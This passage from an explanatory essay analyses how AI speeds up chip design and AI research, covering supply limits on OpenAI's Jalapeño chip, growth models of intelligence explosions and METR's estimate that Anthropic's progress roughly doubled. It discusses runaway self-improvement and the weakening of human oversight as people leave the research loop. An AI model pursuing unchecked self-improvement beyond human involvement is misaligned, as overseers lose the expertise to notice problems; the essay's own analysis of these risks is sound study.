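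These figures don't show how much time AI has already saved, because OpenAI's models were already in use during the nine months. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by the technology research firm Futurum Group, notes that custom AI chips normally take several years and treats the shorter schedule as more important than the chip's performance. According to All About Circuits, Greg Brockman told CNBC that how much the models had shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us". If the work from RTL to tape-out would have taken 18 months without AI, first deployment would have taken 38 months instead of 29, and AI would have sped up the project by a factor of 1.31. But the 18 months is a guess, and the calculation attributes the whole saving to AI.

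### Factories, memory and power

The chip also depends on a crowded supply chain. Jalapeño, like most advanced AI chips, is made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that the company's two most advanced processes, 3 nm and 2 nm, were still in short supply in September 2026.

Building more capacity is slow. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high output now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. It had nearly 25 construction projects under way by October, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on its results. A 3 nm factory it announced that month will not begin volume production until the first half of 2028.

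TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. The same report says TSMC's total capacity has grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage per year. With supply this tight, even a 3% smaller chip is worth having, because it raises output of that one product by about as much as half a year of TSMC's usual growth.

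The finished dies then need packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the factory mounts the computing dies and stacks of memory side by side on a shared base, with very short connections between them. Wei told analysts in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work. Output may reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to industry talk reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). But the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

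Memory comes from other companies, which have their own shortages. In October 2025, the Korean manufacturer SK hynix said it had virtually sold out of memory chips through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). It expected the supply of high-bandwidth memory to remain tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). Each Jalapeño needs 216 gigabytes of this memory, and a better arithmetic circuit does not increase the supply.

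Finally, the chips need electricity. Shan and colleagues write that electricity in data centres limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. Connecting a new site to the grid often takes longer than getting the hardware, so some companies install gas turbines next to their data centres. TSMC's managers, however, said in January 2026 that the supply of wafers was the main limit on AI, because the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years ahead, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript and summary in Chinese. By October, TSMC had sent staff to check on power and construction in the United States, and it still concluded that demand exceeded supply.

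TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors that its customers can use everything it makes. But both accounts may be right, because a cloud company that secured its power years ago can be short of chips while a younger company has the opposite problem. The number of working chips is roughly

min(dies made, dies that the factories can package, dies with memory, dies with power)

Suppose a company could get 100,000 dies, packaging for 80,000 of them, memory for 90,000 and power for 85,000. Packaging limits it to 80,000 working chips. A design change that yields 3% more dies per wafer or lowers power consumption adds no chips. A change that makes each chip do 3% more work without extra memory or power still raises total computing capacity by 3%. The value of a design gain therefore depends on whether it saves the scarce resource.

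OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts, which is 625 systems and 80,000 chips at 160 kilowatts for each 128-chip system. By 2029, OpenAI wants its own chips to fill 10 gigawatts, a hundred times as much. Peddie identifies hardware supply and running data centres, rather than chip design, as the constraints ahead.

### Why faster design still matters

Amdahl's law gives the delay for a single chip, but companies can work on several at once, designing one while the factory makes another. OpenAI was well into developing its second generation of chips, and had started on its third, before the first entered service. Cutting design time from 24 months to 12 lets a team finish six designs in six years instead of three, even if every chip spends just as long in the factory.

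More generations of chips bring more progress only if each one contains something new. Part of the improvement comes from better manufacturing, which faster design does not speed up. TSMC says that its A14 process, due for volume production in 2028, will use 25–30% less power than its 2 nm process at the same speed. If two chips are designed a year apart for the same process, the second gets no further gain from manufacturing, so it must improve through its architecture and circuits. Jalapeño's revised version improved performance per watt by 25%, not far short of what a chip would gain by moving to A14. This suggests that there is still plenty of room to improve architecture and circuits.

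A shorter schedule also lets engineers work from more recent information. They have to guess what kinds of model a chip will run when it enters service, and language models can change a lot in 29 months. OpenAI made major changes to Jalapeño up to the day it froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome. A company that can start nine months later and still finish on the same date has nine more months to see how models are changing.

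Cheaper design would make specialised chips worthwhile for smaller uses. If a specialised chip lowers the cost of some kind of computation by 20% and costs $500 million to design, a company must spend more than $2.5 billion on that computation to come out ahead. If AI reduces the design cost to $100 million, the threshold falls to $500 million. This supports the argument from Kokotajlo's forum discussion that custom hardware was the larger prize. But specialised chips compete with other chips for the same wafers. When Amazon sent more AI chip designs for manufacture in 2026, TSMC gave Amazon's chip unit more of its scarce 3 nm capacity. During a shortage, an extra design mostly changes which chips the factories make, and it adds to the world's computation only if the new chip provides more computation per wafer.

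Engineers can also use faster tools to consider more designs before they choose. If the performance of possible designs has a standard deviation of 5%, the best of two will be about 3% above average, the best of ten about 8% and the best of 100 about 13%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few alternatives.

Picking the best design also requires comparing unbuilt designs accurately. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's measured performance to within 5%. That is good for a simulator, but 5% is no smaller than the differences between designs in this example. If the simulator's errors were as large as those differences and varied from design to design, the design that looked best out of 100 would be about 9% above average instead of 13%. An AI system that proposes thousands of architectures would reach this limit quickly, and improving the simulator's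 accuracy might then help more than making the system more inventive.

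## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

A single gain, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, does not necessarily lead to another. In steady growth, gains continue at the same percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth speeds up only when the doublings get shorter.

World population grew in this way for a long time. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and another 660 years to double again, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* The doubling that began in 1960 took 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people who might think of a better way to farm. Population growth has since slowed, and Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration in AI to end too, as the technology approaches physical limits.

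When AI helps to improve AI there is always some feedback, but it can be too weak to cause acceleration.

### A model of the loop

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that much of this debate still uses. In one form, it reads

g = k·E^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.8, doubling effort raises the growth rate by 74% instead of 100%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 24%.

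If the technology does some of the research itself, effort rises as A rises. Suppose that E = A^s, where s is the strength of the feedback. Then

g = k·A^(λs − β)

and growth accelerates only if λs is greater than β. With these illustrative values, s has to be above 0.5.

At s = 0.1, when AI has automated a few tasks, the exponent is 0.08 − 0.4 = −0.32, so each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 20% (2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.80). At s = 0.7, the exponent is 0.56 − 0.4 = 0.16, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 12%. The table shows how these cases diverge if the first doubling takes a year in each.

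| Feedback s | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% lower | 12 years | 47 years |
| 0.1 | 20% lower | 7 years | 33 years |
| 0.5 | unchanged | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12% higher | 4 months | 6 years |

In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that A reaches infinity after about nine and a half years. No real technology can do that, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the growth first.

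The table also leaves out hiring, which is how most industries have kept growing while ideas got harder to find. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, and λs is less than β, technology settles into steady growth at

g = λn / (β − λs)

If the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, technology grows by 10% a year without feedback, 12.5% at s = 0.1 and 50% at s = 0.4. A weak loop can therefore raise the growth rate for as long as hiring continues, without causing growth to accelerate. This middle case may describe AI-assisted research fairly well, though people who argue about whether an intelligence explosion will happen tend to overlook it.

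Growth can also be fast while it fades. Suppose a laboratory suddenly gets ten times as much research effort from AI. Its technology then improves 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast. If s is only 0.1 after that, growth slows with every doubling of the technology, but takes about eight doublings to return to its original pace. By then the technology is around 300 times better.

### Why narrow tools leave the loop weak

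The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the research the tools do and how much the tools improve when A does. If a project consists of ten equally important tasks, and the tool for one of them becomes twice as productive whenever A doubles, then s is about 0.1. If seven of the tasks have such tools, s is about 0.7.

AlphaChip does badly on both counts because it only places macros and gains almost nothing from a better TPU. A company could buy a similar tool for every stage and still have an s close to zero if people had to make every improvement to those tools. General language models do better because one improved model can replace the old one in every task that uses it.

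*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates s by multiplying the elasticities of the links in the loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. If 1% better algorithms make a model 0.5% more capable, and a 1% more capable model increases research effort by 0.4%, then s is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If any elasticity is zero, s is zero, however large the others are.

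The links can also weaken as the technology improves, making the acceleration only a "growth spurt". Cunningham and colleagues give two possible reasons. AI may speed up only one of two processes that training needs, until the other takes up nearly all the time. Or the thing being improved, such as a well-tuned kernel, may be near its limit. Narrow optimisers seem especially prone to both problems because they work on one component at a time, often one that engineers have already refined.

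To raise s, a laboratory would have to automate more of its tasks, use tools that improve along with its main models, or let those models run more of the research as computation gets cheaper. Leading laboratories are doing all of this. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop had become strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They calculated that it would be if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 was 9% per point. That estimate relies on Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. However, they also think the effect per point is growing.

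### The time it takes to go round

The equation assumes that every improvement helps at once, but a laboratory has to finish training a model before the model can do any research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "generation time" for how long each round of self-improvement takes, and shows that it determines whether growth can run away to infinity.

Suppose the level of technology, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A². If the growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the gains instead arrive in rounds, with A² added at the end of each, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, but it is still finite after any finite number of rounds. For A to become infinite by a certain date, the length of the rounds has to shrink towards zero.

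Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose chips double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on those chips do all the work on the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so they need one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. But if a factory needs at least a year to produce each new generation, the doublings stop getting shorter after the second one, and speed then doubles once a year.

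Society could struggle to cope with growth far short of infinite, so this does not refute the idea of an intelligence explosion. But it does make short rounds valuable. A software loop that gains 10% every three months more than doubles A in two years, while a chip loop that takes two years would need to gain 114% in its single round to match it. Software rounds have a minimum length too, because training takes roughly three months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could partly get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, though it is unclear how much that would help.

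### Software, chip technology and chip production

Researchers often combine the two exponents of the growth model into one number, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles. With the illustrative values, r is 2. Growth accelerates if r·s is greater than 1. Once AI has completely replaced people and doubling the technology doubles the research effort, s is 1, so growth accelerates if r is greater than 1.

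Under that assumption, Davidson and colleagues estimated r for Forethought's three feedback loops: software, chip technology, and chip production by AI and robots. The delays in the table come from Forethought's related note on how suddenly AI progress might speed up.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | about three months |
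| Chip technology | about 4, perhaps less | 65% | many months |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | years |

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production is one of them. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot technology adds to that growth. Scarce raw materials could limit it, but innovation has so far more than made up for this kind of scarcity. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed the research on growth under advanced AI and reached a compatible conclusion, that fully automating production would raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

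The estimate of r = 4 for chip technology is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues began with 5, reduced it to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and doubled that to 6 because better chips also let a laboratory train more capable models. They then cut it to 4 because the easy gains are running out. Each adjustment is reasonable, but some are nearly as large as the final estimate. Still, the estimate would have to be more than four times too high for r to be below 1.

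The loops can also reinforce each other. Davidson and colleagues add up their r values and put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. They present these as rough judgements that leave out regulation and anything else people might do to slow progress. The probabilities also apply only after AI has taken over the work, so they are little help in predicting what AlphaChip or a faster kernel will lead to.

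A later model, from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), allows for partial automation. In a simulated economy where AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, growth became infinite within six years. This is relevant to narrow chip design tools because a small amount of hardware automation might add to a strong software loop. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, and no collection of narrow tools has come near that.

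### What Moore's law says about returns

The longest record of returns to research in computing comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity is falling in every industry it examined. In semiconductors, it falls by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

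These figures still give a high r for a feedback loop in hardware. A quantity that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. If research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep this up, then r is 35/7, or 5, which matches the figure Davidson and colleagues started from. Ideas did become much harder to find, but an 18-fold increase in effort is small compared with the improvement in chips over the same decades, which was by a factor of millions.

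According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study by Bloom and colleagues, chips are now about 32 million times as dense as they were in 1970, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did. The commentary questions why that doubling should take the same number of people, and whether steady exponential growth should be the default expectation. These are fair objections to the phrase "harder to find", but they don't affect the calculation of r, which depends only on how fast effort and technology have grown.

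*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses 45 years of data on American companies and finds that patents per unit of research have been rising. If patents are a good measure of ideas, the difficulty lies in turning ideas into growth. More patents alone wouldn't help a feedback loop much, since a patent that doesn't lead to a better chip adds nothing to the next round.

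For AI software, the record is shorter and the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that r is probably above 1, meaning that software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

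Cunningham and colleagues used a value of 1 for r. They assumed that research effort triples each year and that algorithmic efficiency does too, so that reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computation as it did a year earlier. But they also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r equal to ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1. The AI agents that now do part of the research may have made effort grow faster than threefold, which would lower r. Determining whether r for software is above or below 1 would require numbers that only the laboratories could supply, and they have not published them.

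### Fifty years of computers designing computers

Chip design is a real test of the loop, because computers have helped design computers for over fifty years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. Engineers began simulating circuits on computers that decade, and in the 1980s software took over much of the placement, wiring and translation of code into gates. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, which would take one person about 6,600 years to draw at one per second.

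Chip design had a feedback loop: faster chips ran better design software, which engineers needed to design the next chips. Yet chip density kept doubling about every two years, and later more slowly, while the industry hired more and more researchers to sustain that growth. If the feedback had been strong enough to cause acceleration, each doubling should have taken less time, or the industry should have needed fewer researchers.

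In the model, this means that λs stayed below β. Design software may still have contributed a great deal, because without it growth might have faded instead of staying steady. The measured r of 5 is the ratio of growth to hiring, λ/(β − λs), so it includes the software's contribution as if it came from human effort. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, as in the earlier example, a ratio of 5 requires s to be 0.3, and the true r, λ/β, is 2. These numbers are only illustrative, since better factory equipment and ideas from other fields also helped. But they suggest that estimates of returns in chip research are too high when they ignore the help researchers already had from their tools.

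Chan and colleagues mention chip-design tools as an earlier feedback loop and argue that AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the whole research process. The older tools did fixed tasks, while people still decided what to build, wrote the code, checked it and developed the manufacturing processes. When a tool saved them time, they used that time to design a larger chip. This history is good evidence that automating a few well-defined tasks does not cause runaway growth, even when the tools are indispensable, but poor evidence about what happens when s gets close to 1, because no industry has reached that point.

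### Can specialised tools add up?

Drexler's argument, that developers can automate AI research task by task without building a general agent, fits the growth model well, because an s of 0.7 has the same effect in the equation whether it comes from one system or from seven. Cunningham and colleagues add support by separating the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. Progress in training software could therefore speed up with an AI that is superb at optimising it but mediocre at running a business. The researchers consider this kind of acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because computers can check the results of such work quickly.

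The opposing view is that research requires all of its tasks to be done, so the slowest one that AI cannot do sets the pace. If AI agents can write and run a thousand experiments a day, but a person has to decide which results matter, results will pile up faster than that person can review them.

A laboratory can ease the bottleneck by moving people. If AI takes over nine of ten equal tasks, the staff from those nine can join the tenth, which then has ten times as many people. With λ at 0.8, the tenth task goes 6.3 times as fast. But this helps only once, and only if the people who used to write code are good at judging results. A better answer to the bottleneck is that AI keeps taking over more tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that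 nobody has good data on which tasks will still need people, or for how long.

Drexler is probably right that general intelligence isn't strictly necessary, but relying only on narrow tools is difficult in practice. Research keeps producing new kinds of task, and for each one somebody has to collect data, define a score and train a tool. Narrow tools can't do that work. In chip design, language models reached the stages that specialised systems had not. A system with broad ability is the easier way to reach a high s, even if it falls well short of AGI.

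Acceleration in one narrow area might also spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built to optimise benchmarks might, for instance, discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly improve their abilities elsewhere too.

### Keeping people in the loop

The AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that AI which improves itself without people is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. Instead, they want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments, so that the people get better at research as well. They believe this would be faster and safer.

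The claim about speed is plausible while people and AI have different strengths. It gets weaker as AI improves, because a system that works much faster than its human partners spends most of its time waiting for them. A company that removed the people would then overtake one that kept them, unless regulation or an agreement stopped it.

The claim about safety is better supported. Chan and colleagues warn that when people take less part in AI research, they may lose the expertise to notice that something has gone wrong.

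Keeping people involved would not necessarily prevent acceleration, though. Suppose people always supply 30% of the research effort and AI supplies the rest, so s cannot exceed 0.7. If r is 2, growth accelerates whenever s is above 0.5, which could still happen. If r is 1.2, s would have to exceed 0.83, so growth could not accelerate. Whether co-improvement would be gradual therefore depends partly on r.

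Weston and Foerster are also making a recommendation more than a forecast, so evidence that AI will soon be able to do research alone would, if anything, make the choice more urgent rather than refute them.

### Experiments and computing power

Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. But even if AI could do all the thinking, its ideas would need testing, and tests run on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

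A thousand times as many researchers with the same number of chips would have a thousandth as much computation each. Choosing their experiments more carefully might help a lot, but at some point another researcher would add very little. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments can show what will work at full scale, computation limits progress much less. Researchers have some success predicting the results of large runs from small ones, but short tests often misled neural architecture search.

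Better algorithms may also need more computation before they are of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability depends on algorithms A and training computation T as follows:

C = min(A, T)·T

If A is 10 and T is 4, capability is 4 × 4 = 16. Raising A to 100 changes nothing, while doubling T to 8 raises capability to 64. Reality is less extreme, but they cite research which found that much of the past progress in algorithms came from improvements that worked best at large scale. Estimates of r from that period may therefore attribute to algorithms gains that also depended on a rapidly growing supply of chips. With the supply fixed, r would be lower.

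Data could run short in a similar way. This is less of a problem for AI research than for most fields, because an agent can change a program, run it and learn from the result within hours, while biologists often have to wait for cells to grow.

These limits are the strongest objection to a software explosion, partly because they would apply however capable AI was. They are a weaker objection to a large speed-up. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that Davidson, after allowing for such constraints, thought the most likely result was about three years of AI progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten.

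If computing power limits software research, better chips become more valuable. AlphaChip and the language models that redesign circuits would then be working on the scarcest resource in AI research, but each round of this self-improvement loop would have to wait for a factory to make the chips.

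## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

The most detailed public attempt to measure the speed-up at a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools had made experienced programmers slower.

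AI improved a great deal between the two studies, but they also measured different things. Researchers can time tasks with and without AI, count what each person produces, ask staff for their own estimates, or track how quickly a laboratory's models improve. Only the last measures progress itself, and it doesn't show what caused it.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

In METR's trial, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. From February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

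METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

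Suppose a developer has two ten-hour jobs, and AI cuts the first to two hours but doesn't help with the second. The total falls from 20 hours to 12, so the work goes 1.67 times as fast. If the developer keeps the first job out of a trial measuring AI's effect, the researchers running it will find no speed-up.

Developers also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR is redesigning the study. The 2025 result was sound evidence about the tools of early 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about those of late 2026.

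### More code is not the same as faster progress

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, offered a way to interpret the eightfold rise in code. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and half on everything else, such as deciding what to write and checking that it works. If each line still needs as much of that other work, the engineer can at most double the amount of code, even if writing it takes no time. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI also does some of the other work, that the extra lines get less thought, or both.

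Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have bothered to do before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so they did not advance the next model by four years of engineering work.

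Anthropic has also run into new bottlenecks. Its engineers struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

### From a faster researcher to a faster laboratory

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers about their own productivity.

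Even if the staff were right, Anthropic's models would not improve four times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's capability depends on how much computation goes into training it and on how efficient the algorithms are. Researchers improve the algorithms, but they also need computation to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the amount of computation for experiments grows as before, algorithms improve faster only by the square root of the speed-up in labour. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, then

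overall speed-up = 0.5 + 0.5·√(speed-up in labour)

| Researchers work | Algorithms improve | Models improve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 10 times as fast | 3.2 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast |

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, worked backwards and estimated that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast for models to improve twice as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the required speedup might now be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

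The agreement between ten and twelve is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the square root. If experiments mattered more and the exponent on labour were 0.3 instead of 0.5, researchers would have to work 39 times as fast, not nine, to triple the rate of algorithmic progress. *My picture of the present in AI* used similar reasoning earlier but started from a smaller gain, estimating that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

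### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided most of these conversions by looking at the models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in late October 2026, and together worked about as many hours as two or three full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation and hiring, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

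The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports, from METR's chart, that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

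*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. METR thought other factors had played a larger part when the faster growth began in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the reasons for these last two judgements because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. The public evidence reasonably supports the finding that progress is faster, but the 80% figure is an informed guess by people who had seen the removed evidence.

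The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of that report was less definite. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Given a range of 1.3 to 3, it makes little sense to treat 1.97 and 2 as different results.

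### Other reasons for a steeper trend

The writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments, that Anthropic's faster progress may partly be catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's scores did not speed up like this until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, and few people credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up because agents were not good enough then.

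The public index fits this account fairly well. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, estimated that the best score from any company rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. If AI had doubled the pace of research across the industry in late 2025, the best score should have started rising faster. But a company that starts behind can gain 29 points a year for a while without changing the industry's best score much. METR also included unreleased models, which the public index leaves out. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the trend. One model is not enough to show that the trend has changed, but if Anthropic keeps its pace now that it leads, the public trend will steepen.

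Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% on different grounds. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computation for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If labour and computation both triple, progress triples. Tripling labour alone would make progress only 1.83 times as fast, and tripling computation alone, 1.64 times. On this reasoning, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because a company can increase the computation for experiments without growing its main training runs any faster.

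Whether the extra computation counts as an effect of AI depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI systems doing research could use them, AI caused the purchase. But the distinction between software and computation matters for a forecast, because a company can copy software at almost no cost, whereas more computation requires factories and power stations.

A steeper line on the index also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so moving from 150 to 160 may be a larger or smaller improvement than moving from 160 to 170. METR's results also depended on how it estimated the difficulty of the test questions.

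Benchmarks may also cover the kinds of work that have improved most. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all consisting mainly of mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

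Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has probably sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and AI seems to have contributed a substantial part of that speedup. It is much less certain that AI contributed most of it, or that other companies have seen the same effect.

### How the forecasts moved

The METR study immediately affected the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who guessed in 2021 that AI chip layout would not matter much. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

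AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate, so a speed-up of 1.5 times becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

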